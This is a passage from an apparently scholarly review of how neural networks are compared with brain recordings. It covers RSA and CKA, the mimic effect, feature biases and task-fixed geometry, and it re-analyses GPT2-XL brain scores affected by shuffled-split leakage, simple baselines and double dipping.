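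Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should be sensitive to stretching. Stretching a linear network's inputs changes how it learns, because learning is fastest along the directions with the most variance, while rotating the inputs has no effect. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar large principal components, so the scale of a direction seems to be meaningful. A measure that ignores stretching would give the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their largest components and a pair that match only in their smallest.

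They also prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps generally gives the same value whatever the layer's activations are, so it can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. Encoding models avoid this problem only because researchers penalize the weights and test the predictions on new stimuli.

As a compromise, researchers can reweight a network's features to fit the brain data before applying RSA. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* does this for each layer of nine vision networks, which it compares with human IT. In the shape-and-colour example, reweighting would raise the correlation from −0.48 to 1. However, reweighting gives up some of the strictness that made RSA attractive, and it requires held-out data again.

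### Centered kernel alignment

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is a close relative of RSA that Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks. It measures the similarity of two stimuli by the dot product of their patterns, meaning the sum of xₖyₖ over all units, instead of by a distance. If X and Y hold the activations of the two systems, with one row per stimulus, and each column has an average of zero, the usual version is

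CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units, but Kornblith and colleagues show that it equals the sum, over all pairs of stimuli, of their similarity in one system times their similarity in the other. CKA is 1 if the two geometries match up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no unit in one system correlates with any unit in the other.

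For the shape-and-colour example, the numerator is 10² + 10² = 200 and the denominator is 10,001, so CKA is about 0.02. This differs from −0.48 partly because CKA can't be negative, but both values indicate that A and B have very different geometries.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA in a case where they knew the right answer. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer should be most similar to the corresponding layer of the other network. CKA identified these correspondences reliably, but methods based on canonical correlation analysis, which mostly ignore stretching, did not. The section "Whether the methods can recognise the right model" discusses harder tests of this kind.

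Unlike RSA, CKA includes the similarity of each stimulus to itself, and with many units and few stimuli, these terms dominate its sums. For 100 stimuli and two sets of 10,000 random units, CKA is about 0.99. This is a serious problem for brain data, which often have many more voxels than stimuli. Unbiased estimators exist, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) is about applying them.

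With enough stimuli, RSA and CKA often agree. In the scene-perception study that used correlation distance, repeating the main analyses with CKA gave consistent results. But this agreement does little to rule out confounds, because both methods compare the same pairs of stimuli.

### The same geometry from different features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that a high RSA score isn't strong evidence that two systems work alike, even though RSA has no fitted weights. One system might respond only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. A glossy balloon and a light bulb are alike in both shininess and shape, and a dog differs from them in both. With enough stimuli like these, the two systems' dissimilarity matrices will be highly correlated, although the systems respond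 to different things. Dujmović and colleagues call this the *mimic effect*.

To test whether this can happen in realistic networks, they trained a standard vision network to sort photographs into ten categories. They also trained other copies of the network on altered versions of the photographs, each with one added pixel whose position depended only on the category. These copies learned to use only the pixel, classifying new photographs perfectly with it and performing near chance without it.

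For one set of copies, the team chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the normal network. When the test images contained the pixel, the RSA score between these copies and the normal network was about as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower for copies whose pixel positions were arranged differently.

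They then did the same with recordings from macaque IT, using 3,200 images from eight categories and a patch of 5 × 5 pixels instead of a single pixel. With suitable patch positions, networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkey data as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The result is striking, but the comparison is rather artificial because the team derived the patch positions from the monkeys' dissimilarity matrix, and the monkeys had seen the images without patches.

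Their last experiment avoids the first of these problems. They used a set of images often used to compare humans, monkeys and networks. The images showed human and animal faces and bodies and two kinds of inanimate object. They placed the telltale pixels by hand according to the obvious hierarchy, with the pixels for animate things close together, those for faces closer still, and so on. Networks trained on these pixels matched the geometry of human IT as well as a normally trained network did. The match was significantly worse when the pixel positions were random.

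The last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues shows that a network can reach the usual score on this image set by reproducing a coarse hierarchy of categories. Colour, texture and shape may all follow that hierarchy, since dogs and cats share many visual features that ships lack. I would not conclude from this that ordinary vision networks match the brain because of confounds, and Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that. They say that confounds in natural photographs, if there are any, would be difficult to find.

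The usual precautions don't help much against a confound in the stimuli. Testing on held-out images fails if the confound is in those images too. Other researchers had already found that the choice of distance measure can change an RSA score considerably, but a better measure wouldn't remove the confound.

Changing the stimuli can help researchers tell two systems apart. Dujmović and colleagues give an example in which one system is sensitive to the distance between points in a plane and the other to the angle between them as seen from the origin. Two clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1) are far apart in both distance and angle, so the systems' geometries match. Clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8) are far apart in distance but lie in the same direction from the origin, so the match mostly disappears. They call this dependence on the stimuli the *modulation effect*, and it is a reason to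 distrust a score from a single image set. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, argues that researchers will have to manipulate images to remove such confounds.

Some philosophers would object that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations in the same system. If so, two systems with the same geometry represent the stimuli alike by definition, even if one uses shininess and the other shape. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the similarity would still change with the stimuli, and that most neuroscientists want to know which features the visual system uses. I think this is right. The philosophical view may justify the claim that the two systems share a geometry, but it doesn't show that they share a computation.

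### Easy features dominate the distances

In the shape-and-colour example, colour barely affects the distances in A, even though A codes it perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found that training can produce such imbalances unintended (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024).

In the simplest experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report an easy feature and a hard one. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The features were independent and equally important to the task, and the network learned to report both perfectly. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained far more of the variance. On a plot of that layer's first two principal components, the points formed two clusters that depended only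 on the easy feature. With only those two components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly but was at chance on the hard one.

The network used its small signal for the hard feature. Shifting the activations along the corresponding direction reversed the network's answer about the hard feature without changing its answer about the easy one. This took smaller shifts than reversing its answer about the easy feature. So the variance that a feature explains can be a poor guide to how much the network depends on it.

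The order of learning also matters. The network normally learns the easy feature first. When the researchers trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Part of the remaining gap arises because a complicated feature can be represented in more ways. Features that were common in the training data also explained more variance than equally difficult rare ones.

These biases also affect RSA. Lampinen and colleagues trained many networks on different pairs of features and compared them all. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features, though ideally networks that compute the same features would be the most similar. The results were much the same with cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of a pattern.

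The bias is common but not universal. Some vision networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first. A certain combination of training settings also slightly reversed the bias in the simple network. These exceptions make the effect hard to correct for, because researchers can't assume that the largest signals represent the easiest features.

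This bias could make the similarity score between a network and a brain too low or too high. A network and a brain area that compute the same features may have different geometries because they learned those features in a different order. Lampinen and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that if brains have the same bias, explaining most of the variance in a recording "might not be much of an achievement", since the most interesting signals could be small. Encoding models would have the same problem.

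Similar geometry is still evidence that two systems share some computations, but we can't infer that they share all of them. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that a network trained on both easy and hard features looks like one trained only on the easy features because their computations partly overlap. One remedy is to compare only the information relevant to a particular decision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) decodes a classification decision from each system and measures whether the decisions correlate from image to image. This removes large signals unrelated to the task, but the researcher has to choose the task.

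### When a task fixes the geometry

So far, systems that compute the same thing have sometimes differed in their geometry. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this can go. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function, which compute

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁x is the pattern of hidden activations, and W₂ holds the readout weights that turn this pattern into the output. Such a network has hidden activations to compare, and the mathematics is manageable.

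For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ without changing the output for any input, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. But the hidden pattern changes from W₁x to QW₁x, and Q can stretch it by any amount. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the readout cancels or ignores them.

Braun and colleagues derived a formula that describes every pair of weight matrices that minimizes the error on the training data. To show how much these solutions can differ, they used a task in which a network links items to their positions in a hierarchy. In one optimal solution, the hidden patterns of the items, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. This network's similarity matrix is highly structured, but the structure is unrelated to the hierarchy.

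The freedom shrinks if the network has to minimize something else besides the error:

| What else the network minimizes | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| The size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Nearly arbitrary |
| The size of the hidden activations and the readout weights | Fixed by the task |
| The size of both sets of weights | Fixed by the task and the statistics of the inputs |

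Here, "size" means the sum of squares, and "fixed" means fixed up to rotation, which doesn't affect the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues call the fixed geometries *task-specific* and the others *task-agnostic*.

They then looked for practical reasons why a system might have a task-specific geometry. Doing well on new data is not enough, and neither is being robust to noise in the inputs, because some task-agnostic solutions are optimal in both respects. Being robust to noise in the weights is enough. A disturbance in a readout weight has an effect proportional to the hidden activation it multiplies, and a disturbance in an input weight gets multiplied by the readout weights. If the noise in the two layers is scaled suitably, the expected extra error grows with

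‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs. This is the quantity in the third row of the table, so the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights are the ones whose geometry the task fixes.

In the shape-and-colour example, suppose A and B are the hidden layers of two networks that must each report shape and colour at scale 1. A's readout multiplies shape by 0.1 and colour by 1, and B's does the reverse, so the outputs are identical. After we subtract the averages, A's squared hidden activations sum to 101 and its squared readout weights to 1.01, for a total of 102.01. B has the same total. A network that codes both features at scale 1 has a total of 2 + 2 = 4, the lowest possible, and noise in its weights does about 1/25 as much damage. Two networks that reach this minimum have the same geometry up to rotation, so their RSA score is 1, compared with −0.48 for A and B.

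RSA regains some of its value if both systems have the geometry that best withstands noise in the weights. Two such systems that perform the same task on the same stimuli must have matching geometries, so a low RSA score would be evidence that they compute different functions. Without this condition, a low score could simply mean that the systems reached different solutions to the same task. Braun and colleagues simulated networks drifting among equally good solutions. RSA scores that involved task-agnostic networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function, while scores between task-specific networks stayed constant.

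A high score doesn't establish that two systems compute the same function. The formula for the geometry depends on how similar the correct outputs are to one another, so a network that swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" has the same similarity matrix as one that doesn't. Confounded stimuli can also make different functions look alike. Conversely, two task-specific networks that compute the same function don't match perfectly if one has minimized its weights and the other its hidden activations, unless the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

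Encoding scores also depended on the kind of solution. A network predicted another's activations only slightly better on average when both computed the same function. Whether the predicting network was task-agnostic mattered more, because such networks carry extra information about the input that the regression can use.

Real networks are nonlinear, and Braun and colleagues could not derive all the solutions for those, so they trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognize handwritten digits. Starting from small random weights, it developed a task-specific geometry on its own. They then rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training set. They also altered networks without changing the output at all, for example by adding units that the readout ignores. Most of these changes made the networks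 more sensitive to noise in the weights, as the linear theory predicts.

Whether the condition holds for a given network and brain is an empirical question. Training often favours small weights, which pushes networks toward meeting it. Real synapses fluctuate in strength, so brains may well be under similar pressure. But *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that when recurrent networks (networks that feed their activity back into themselves) were trained on the same task, CKA still grouped them by architecture. The task alone did not determine their geometry, and brains differ from artificial networks far more than these architectures differ from one another.

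Recordings over time might partly test whether a task determines the geometry of a brain area's responses. In several species and brain areas, the neural responses to a stimulus drift while behaviour stays the same. If an area keeps a task-specific geometry, this drift should amount to a rotation, which preserves the distances between the responses to different stimuli. If those distances change while the task and the animal's performance do not, the task does not determine the area's geometry, and a low RSA score between the area and a network would be weak evidence about whether the two compute the same function.

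## When leakage and simple features produce the score

Confounds are as much a problem for encoding models as for RSA. The best-documented case is the 2021 language result, in which GPT2-XL came close to the noise ceiling on two of three sets of recordings. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) re-analysed all three sets and found that very simple features could account for most of the network's success. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to more than 40 models. Idan Blank, a co-author of the 2021 paper, worked on both later studies.

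The three data sets are small:

| Data | Recording | Participants | Stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | fMRI | 10 | 627 sentences in 168 short passages |
| Sentences | ECoG | 5 | 52 sentences of eight words each |
| Stories | fMRI | 5 | 8 stories, 1,317 scans |

### How neighbouring moments leak

Brain activity at one moment usually resembles brain activity a moment later, a property called *temporal autocorrelation*. In fMRI, this is partly because the blood response to an event spreads over several seconds. Scanner signals also drift, and people become tired or distracted for a while. Some of the resemblance comes from the stimulus, since consecutive sentences tend to be about the same thing.

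This matters when researchers divide the recordings into data for fitting the regression and data for testing it. With *shuffled splits*, they assign sentences or scans to the two groups at random, so the second sentence of a passage may be in the test data while the first and third are in the fitting data. With *contiguous splits*, they reserve unbroken stretches, such as whole passages or stories, for testing. Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits.

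Suppose a participant is distracted during a passage about bees, and the signal in some voxel is low throughout. GPT2-XL has similar activations for all the sentences in the passage because they share a topic and the network receives the earlier sentences as context. The regression can therefore learn from three of the sentences that "bee" activations go with a low signal, and correctly predict a low signal for the fourth. The distraction had nothing to do with bees, but it raises the brain score. Feghhi and colleagues point out that a large part of neural activity is unrelated to the task, so the regression has a lot of this kind of signal to predict.

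### A baseline without language

To find out how much a model could gain this way, the team built a baseline that contains no words at all. They call it the *orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model*, or OASM. It starts with a table that has one row and one column for each sentence, with a 1 where a sentence's row meets its own column and zeros everywhere else. At this stage, no two sentences have anything in common. A smoothing filter then spreads each 1 to neighbouring sentences, but never past the end of the passage. For two passages of three sentences, the result looks roughly like this:

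| Sentence | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

If A1 and A3 are in the fitting data and the voxel's signal was high for both, the regression gives the first three columns positive weights and predicts a high signal for A2. If all of passage A is in the test data, the first three columns contain only zeros during the fit, so the regression can't estimate their weights. OASM therefore can't predict anything under contiguous splits. For the other two data sets, the team smoothed over the words within a sentence and the scans within a story. They tried 48 filter widths, to match the 48 GPT2-XL layers from which they picked the best.

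Under shuffled splits, OASM predicted the recordings in all three data sets about as well as GPT2-XL or better. GPT2-XL never did significantly better, with any of the three methods the team used to combine its activations over the words of a sentence, and with or without a ridge penalty. In the 2024 analysis, OASM's R² on the stories was over 100 times GPT2-XL's.

Hadidi and colleagues also used variance partitioning, because two models can score equally well by predicting different parts of the signal. OASM accounted for over 80% of the variance GPT2-XL explained on the passages, over 50% on the sentences and nearly 100% on the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to OASM significantly improved the prediction in about 20% of voxels, 30% of electrodes and none of the 60 brain regions in the story data.

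The problem was smaller in the ECoG data, probably because electrical signals respond faster than blood flow. Sentences in the same passage are similar in meaning, so some of the variance that OASM predicts may well reflect language rather than an artefact. But these data can't separate that part from the rest, and a score that a table containing no words can match is weak evidence about how the brain processes language.

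### What changed under contiguous splits

Shuffled splits raised the scores and also changed how the layers ranked. On the passages, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored best under shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored best under contiguous ones. Across the 48 layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the team combined activations over words. On the stories, the ranking also tended to reverse when the team averaged or summed the activations, but not when it used only the last word or word piece. On the sentences, the two rankings broadly agreed. A researcher who used the best layer to infer what kind of processing a brain area does could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same passages, depending on how the data were split.

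Several of the 2021 paper's comparisons between networks also failed to hold up. Schrimpf and colleagues had compared two kinds of transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They found that unidirectional transformers such as GPT2-XL, which process each word using only the words before it, predicted brain responses better than bidirectional ones, which also use the words after it. Hadidi and colleagues found no consistent advantage for unidirectional transformers on any data set when they used contiguous splits and the best way of combining activations for each network.

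Part of the original advantage came from using only the activations at the last word or word piece of each sentence, which in the passages is always the full stop. With this method, a unidirectional network scored significantly higher than a bidirectional one in 51.1% of the comparisons on the passages, even under contiguous splits. With averages or sums over the sentence, it did so in fewer than 10%. This may be because a unidirectional network has the whole sentence available only at the end, while a bidirectional network has it available at every word and need not collect it at the full stop.

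The 2021 paper had also reported that networks that did well on one data set did well on the others. But when the team compared each pair of data sets using each of the three methods, leaving out two models based on static word vectors, they found a significant correlation in only one of nine cases. *Static word vectors*, of which GloVe is a common example, give each word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money have identical vectors. Contextual models take the surrounding words into account.

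The most influential claim was that networks that predict the next word better also predict brain activity better. Hadidi and colleagues tested 36 of the original models, using the original next-word scores. Under contiguous splits, the correlation was significant only when they included the static models, which do poorly at both tasks. Among contextual models alone, it was not significant on any of the three data sets. The original correlation therefore seems to reflect leakage and the gap between static and contextual models more than any steady benefit from better next-word prediction.

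### Position, length and word vectors

Contiguous splits stop the leak but don't remove simple stimulus properties that recur in every passage or story. The team therefore built a second baseline from *position and word rate*. For the passages, it uses each sentence's position, from first to fourth, and its number of words. For the isolated sentences, it uses the position of each word, including a signal that rises steadily from the first word to the eighth. For the stories, it combines the number of words in each two-second scan with signals that rise at the start of the story and then stay flat.

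These few numbers performed about as well as GPT2-XL on the sentences, and at least as well on the stories. On the passages, they only matched static word vectors, so the team added GloVe to the baseline. The combined baseline accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained there. Position and word rate alone accounted for over 80% on the sentences and nearly 100% on the stories, although the story figure is unstable because GPT2-XL explained so little of that data. Adding GPT2-XL to the baselines significantly improved prediction in only about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the story regions. The main results were similar for three other language models, including one from the Llama family.

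The 2024 analysis added features to the baseline step by step for the two experiments that make up the passage data. The percentages show how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance each set accounted for:

| Features in the baseline | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + static word vectors | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + separate vectors for word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
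| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Most of the gain comes from knowing which words are in the sentence. Distinguishing between senses of a word, such as the two senses of "bank", adds only a few points, and so does sentence structure. The team made the structure features by averaging GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words. These features therefore help to show what makes up GPT2-XL's score, but they aren't a simpler alternative to the network.

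The total variance GPT2-XL explained is also small. Feghhi and colleagues report that the model on its own reached an average R² of about 0.034 on the passages. The 2021 paper's ceiling of 0.32 is a correlation, which corresponds to about 10% of the variance. Against that ceiling, GPT2-XL explained roughly a third of the explainable variance, far below the original figure of nearly 100%. This comparison is rough because the two teams averaged over voxels differently and the ceiling itself may be too low.

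The brain areas may still respond to language, even though position and sentence length predict their activity. In the sentence data, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word, and the researchers who collected the data interpreted the rise as the brain constructing meaning. If they were right, a position signal would still predict this activity well. Many of the sentences also have similar grammar, so a word's position helps predict its role. Hadidi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain responses reflect position, linguistic content that varies with position, or both.

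The overlap makes the passage data poorly suited to testing which aspects of language produce the score, though an earlier study had used the same data to argue that the match depends more on word meanings than on syntax. Position and word rate accounted for around 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what the sentence-structure features explained.

### Why untrained networks scored well

Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2-XL reached about half of the ceiling even with random weights. They suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make a network's computations more brain-like, and other researchers designed models around this idea. The re-analysis explained the untrained network's score with two simple features, position and word rate. These accounted for over 98% of what the untrained network explained in each data set, and adding the network to them did not significantly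 improve the prediction in any voxel, electrode or region.

Feghhi and colleagues also worked out how a random network carries this information. One step in each layer applies a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones to nearly zero. Even if the inputs average zero, the outputs have a positive average. The sum of the activations for all the words in a sentence therefore grows with the number of words, and a regression can estimate the sentence's length from that sum.

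Information about position enters the network's representations even more directly. GPT2-XL adds one list of numbers to the first word of its input, another to the second, and so on. These lists are random before training, but they are the same for every passage. The representations of the third sentences in two passages therefore have something in common, whatever the sentences are about. In the 384-sentence experiment, the best layer in six of ten random networks was the input layer, where the network has not yet combined any words.

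The untrained network does predict brain responses to new passages, but its score is not evidence that the architecture processes language as the brain does.

### What survived

In the re-analysis with contiguous splits, GPT2-XL still predicted all three data sets better than OASM, which scored zero. The differences were statistically significant, but two of the data sets have only five participants, and with so few the test can barely reach significance even when every participant shows the same effect. The story result is the weakest, because GPT2-XL had performed at chance on the stories in the 2024 analysis, which used only the last word piece and a different statistical test.

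Contextual models also consistently beat static word vectors on all three data sets, as the 2021 paper had reported. Position signals may explain part of this gap, because static vectors contain no information about where a word occurs. But on the passages, GPT2-XL scored significantly higher than position, word rate and GloVe together under two of the three methods of combining its activations. Some of the recorded brain activity therefore seems to depend on more than the individual words and their positions. The section "Why networks predict brain activity" covers competing accounts of what else it depends on.

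The analysis may also understate this remainder. The regression has to estimate weights for the 1,600 units in a GPT2-XL layer from a few hundred noisy responses, which is much harder than estimating them for a baseline with five features. Hadidi and colleagues gave each set of features its own penalty to reduce overfitting, but they acknowledge that it could still put large models at a disadvantage. With several hours of recordings per person, the gap between GPT2-XL and the simple features might be larger.

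### How far the criticism reaches

Nastase (2025), in *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, agreed with the methodological criticism but worried that readers would use it to dismiss the whole field. Most groups had not made the mistake. A spot check found contiguous splits or fully separate test stimuli in work from several of the main laboratories, and many fMRI studies since 2016 had included word rate as a control. The published version of the re-analysis includes a wider count, in which only one of 28 language studies using data sets other than the three from the 2021 paper had shuffled its splits. The practice was concentrated in studies of those three data sets. The team found eight studies that had shuffled their splits, and only one of them clearly said so.

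Nastase also called the three data sets "weird", at least to someone who works with long, natural stories. They have few participants, who read isolated sentences or very short passages. Larger studies support some of the results that failed on these data sets. Caucheteux and King (2022) found a relationship between next-word prediction and brain scores in fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, and Antonello and Huth (2024) found one in people who each listened to five hours of stories. Hadidi and colleagues accept that the wider literature leans towards such a relationship, though not uniformly, since one study found it within types of model but not across them. Their negative result therefore applies to the three data sets and not to language models in general.

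Nastase is also concerned about the choice of voxels. Both the 2021 paper and the re-analysis covered only areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. This selection favours voxels that are highly active for any sentence, whereas an encoding model needs voxels whose activity differs from one sentence to the next. It might also incidentally favour position and word rate. Hadidi and colleagues reply that activity in these areas does vary reliably between sentences, but they list the restriction among their limitations.

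The review also found a small leak in the re-analysis itself. The preprint standardised the features before splitting the data, so the test data affected the averages and standard deviations. The published version computes these from the fitting data alone. Nastase adds that contiguous splits are only a minimum, and that stricter tests include predicting responses to an entirely new story, to words absent from the fitting data, or in a different person.

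Shuffled splits can inflate scores even when the stories are long. Binhuraib and colleagues compared shuffled and contiguous splits on recordings of 18 people who heard a 56-minute story and 49 who heard *The Little Prince*. Contiguous splits gave substantially lower scores in both datasets. Removing the scans at the boundaries between fitting and test data lowered the scores further, because the last scan of one stretch still resembles the first scan of the next.

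On these two data sets and a third, in which eight people listened to several hours of stories, GPT-2 and another language model predicted language areas better than word rate or static word vectors did. This supports the view that simple features did unusually well on the 2021 data sets. But the team scored each set of features separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the variance the language models explained could also be explained by word rate.

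Fodor (2025), in *How well do language models describe the brain?*, reached a more cautious conclusion from six fMRI data sets with 74 participants in total. To limit autocorrelation, Fodor cut the stories into sentences and estimated one brain response per sentence. Every model correlated significantly with every data set, whether the comparison used encoding models or RSA. Language models usually beat static word vectors, but the advantage was modest and varied between data sets. Together, these studies suggest that contextual models have an advantage, but a smaller one than the early scores implied.

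### Networks trained on proteins

In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) tested whether any large transformer would predict brain responses, whatever its training data. The test used three networks that had learned to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Their architectures and training task were similar to those of the bidirectional language models in the comparison, which had learned to fill in missing words. Parra gave all the models the sentences from the 243-sentence passage experiment and used them to predict the fMRI responses of its six participants. The protein networks had brain scores of at most 0.03, while the weakest language model scored 0.23.

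This shows that training on text matters and that size and architecture alone don't produce the score. But the test is less informative about leakage and simple features, because a control can only rule out a confound that it shares with the model under test.

Parra used five-fold cross-validation but does not describe the splits as contiguous. If they were shuffled, a language model could benefit from having similar activations for sentences on the same topic. A network trained on proteins would not be expected to have similar activations for two English sentences about bees, so it would lack this benefit as well as knowledge of language. The near-zero scores also suggest that the protein networks did not encode sentence length or position in a usable form. In the same experiment, Feghhi and colleagues found that those two features alone reached an R² of 0.031, compared with 0.037 for GPT2-XL.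 A better control would be a network that encodes length, position and topic but has no other knowledge of language.

Parra also removed the language models' information about word positions, and their scores dropped by up to 0.4. Parra takes this as a sign that the match depends on the structure of language. That may be so, but position information also helps a network represent a sentence's length, so the scores could also have dropped because the models lost information about length.

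### A stricter test that nothing passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much higher bar. The test, called L-PACT, uses two sets of recordings from electrodes in or on the brain and one set of MEG recordings, all from people following films, stories or a podcast. It covers six small language models, the largest of which is Qwen3-1.7B. To count as aligned with the brain, a model has to meet four conditions:

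- Its activations predict held-out recordings better than simple features do, and better than the best of several severe controls. These include random numbers with the same autocorrelation, the model's own activations shifted in time, and activations for shuffled words.
- The pattern of its match across recording sites resembles the pattern of relations among the sites themselves, again more than for any control.
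- Removing a particular kind of information, such as how surprising each word is, harms the prediction of the matching brain responses more than that of others.
- The match is large enough relative to the reliability of the recordings.

The result also has to hold up against the controls throughout and replicate across recordings. A very good prediction can't make up for failing another condition. Jia combined the evidence into 146 overall comparisons, and none met any of the four conditions. Jia concludes that the controls explain the apparent matches.

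However, the raw scores make this conclusion hard to interpret. Only 35 of the 138 predictive comparisons that used correlation had a score above zero. In the other 103, the language model did not predict the recordings, so there was no apparent match for the controls to explain. Since many other studies do find positive scores, this failure could be due to the small models, the processing of the recordings or the way the regression handled them. It is weak evidence about whether an ordinary positive score would stay positive after applying the controls.

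The data were also limited and uneven. MEG recordings supplied 134 of the 146 overall comparisons, and requiring complete data left each data set with only one independent unit for estimating the uncertainty of the models' advantage over the controls. The choice of control also mattered. When Jia compared the models with the average of the three best controls instead of the single best one, 25 of 414 predictive comparisons passed the first condition, but no overall comparison passed.

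Jia checked that the test can give a positive result. The test detected a simulated signal that met all four conditions, and in one data set the pattern from one recording session matched the pattern from another. But the simulated signal was so strong that the model predicted it with a score of 0.99, whereas real brain scores are often a small fraction of that. In the podcast data, even one person's brain did not match another's well enough to pass the second condition overall. The checks show that the procedure works when the signal is strong, but not whether it could detect a realistic one.

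A month later, in June 2026, Jia published *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, a follow-up on the same three data sources. It used eight models and found widespread positive predictions. In the two electrode data sets, 67 of 432 comparisons now beat both the simple features and the matched controls, but the advantage did not hold on average across participants. The pattern of the match across recording sites still fell short of the best controls.

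## When the reasoning is circular

An argument is circular if its premises include its conclusion. Comparisons of networks and brains can be circular because of how researchers select their data, or because the stimuli already contain the pattern that researchers attribute to the brain. They can also be circular when researchers use each to support claims about the other, or when the network learned from text that human brains produced.

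### Selecting and testing on the same data

Neuroscientists record far more than they can report, so they select the voxels, electrodes or network layers that look most promising. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) warns against *double dipping*, which means using the same data to select the measurements and to test the result. Every measurement contains some noise, so choosing the best ones also means choosing those in which the noise happened to be favourable.

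They demonstrated the effect with fMRI recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. The participants judged whether each object was animate in one task and whether it was pleasant in the other. The team first used all the data to select voxels in IT cortex that responded differently to any two conditions. They then split the recordings, training a simple classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

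The classifier did equally well when the team replaced the recordings with random numbers. Splitting the data into odd and even runs gave no protection, because the selection had favoured voxels whose noise happened to look similar in both. After the team corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so that finding was entirely an artefact. Accuracy for the type of object fell only to about 75%, so that finding was real but exaggerated.

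Double dipping was common at the time. Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 may have. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not think all of these papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion can be small or affect only a side result.

Choosing a layer in encoding studies creates the same risk. Suppose all 48 layers of GPT2-XL have a true brain score of 0.10, and we measure each score with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 48 such errors averages about 2.23 standard deviations above zero, so the best layer will score about 0.145, or 0.045 too high. For a network with 12 layers, the overshoot is about 0.033. The deeper network would therefore look better by 0.012 just because it has more layers to choose from.

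The real overshoot is usually smaller. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, and researchers test them on the same recordings, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. If the errors of every two layers correlate at ρ, the average overshoot is

0.045 × √(1 − ρ)

which is only 0.014 when ρ is 0.9. It also shrinks if one layer is truly much better than the others, because noise will then rarely change which layer wins.

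The remedy is to make every choice that affects the score, including the choice of voxels, on one part of the data and report the score on another. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) did this in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* when they decoded words from electrode recordings. For each held-out fifth of the data, they chose the electrodes using only the other four fifths.

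### A pattern that is already in the stimuli

Testing on separate data does not help if the stimuli alone would produce the result. This is the main issue in a dispute over another claim from the same study, that the brain, like GPT-2, constantly predicts the next word.

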